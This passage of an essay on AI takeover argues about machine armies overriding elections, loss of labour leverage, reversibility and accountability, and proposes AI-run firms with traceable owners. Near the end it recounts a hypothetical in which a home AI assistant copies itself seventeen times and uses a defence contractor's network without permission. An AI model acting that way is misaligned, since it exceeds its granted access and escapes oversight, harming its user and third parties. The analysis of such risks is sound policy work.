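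Votes also depend on officials and soldiers. When a president loses an election and refuses to leave, the result counts only if they stop taking his orders. With a machine army that obeyed him regardless, he could ignore the result. Voters therefore protect themselves best by deciding whom automated forces must obey before machines replace the people who enforce election results.

The last objection is that the worst-off have already suffered this loss. Someone who is stateless, starving or in forced labour has no leverage to lose, and may hear a warning about machines in 2040 as an insult. Carvalho's own precedent for what AI might do is colonialism, which has already taken indigenous people's land, children and ways of life.

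The sceptics are right that takeover would not be humanity's first disempowerment, and it will make no difference to a person who dies of hunger next year. But many groups who had lost almost everything later won some of it back. Black South Africans under apartheid could not vote in national elections, but the economy ran on their labour, and their strikes helped to end white rule. If AI removed the power that comes from labour, those at the bottom would have more to fear than most, because they have the fewest other ways to make anyone listen. A takeover would take away their chance of a better life even if it left their present condition unchanged.

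### Reversibility, losers and accountability

Societies have reversed extreme inequality before. Irwin and colleagues describe "Engels' Pause", the period from 1790 to 1830 when British output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. Living standards later recovered, and Carvalho credits universal suffrage and the welfare state with keeping the industrial revolution from ending in catastrophe. On his account, people won those reforms largely because elites needed their work and feared their anger. An AI takeover would be harder to reverse because it would weaken that bargaining power.

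People might also lose the skills they would need to take over again. When DeepMind's AlphaCode program went from matching the median entrant in coding contests to beating 85 per cent of entrants, a school pupil had less reason to learn to code. Carvalho fears that such choices could compound, as fewer people learn a skill and fewer are left to teach it. He compares this to the sharp decline of literacy in Europe after the fall of the Western Roman Empire, a decline that took centuries to reverse.

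That recovery is also a reason to doubt that any loss of control must be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they describe "effectively irreversible", but they infer this from the incentives, and there is no past case to check it against. Automated systems might break down, or rivals might ally themselves with people, as Bales suggests some AI systems could. Still, a takeover would probably be much harder to reverse than inequality has been.

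An AI takeover would also differ from existing inequality in who loses. Some people benefit from inequality, and they usually defend it. Whether anyone would benefit from a takeover depends on whether the AI systems obey anyone. In Carvalho's scenario they obey their owners, who live in luxury. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, even the owners of capital may lose power. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders who cannot follow what their AI managers are doing could lose power in a similar way. If AI systems seized power, shares would keep their value only to the extent that those systems chose to honour them.

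Today's elites therefore have a selfish reason to prevent AI from escaping human control, but not to prevent ordinary inequality. This partly supports Kate Crawford's suggestion that fear of AI takeover comes naturally to people near the top. Cleaners and billionaires also share an interest in keeping AI under human control, though their interests differ over which humans should control it.

Finally, people in unequal societies can blame and remove those in power. Voters can dismiss a minister, and courts can jail a company director. If a junta seized power with the help of AI, its members would be hard to remove or punish, but everyone would know who they were. A gradual loss of control to AI could leave nobody who had both made a given decision and understood it.

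*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an example, set in 2030, of how this could begin with something trivial. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change.

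They propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would own. The law would recognise its contracts and payments only if they carried the company's digital certificate, so investigators could trace each one to an owner. The AI managers would also have a reason to obey the law, because a court could seize the money and computing power they needed for their goals.

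This would solve part of the problem, because a victim would have someone to sue and an owner who could have prevented the harm might have to pay for it. But like the directors of the AI-run freight company, an owner could be liable for the agents and still be unable to follow what they do or stop them. The threat to seize an AI company's assets also works only while people run the courts and can still switch off the computers.
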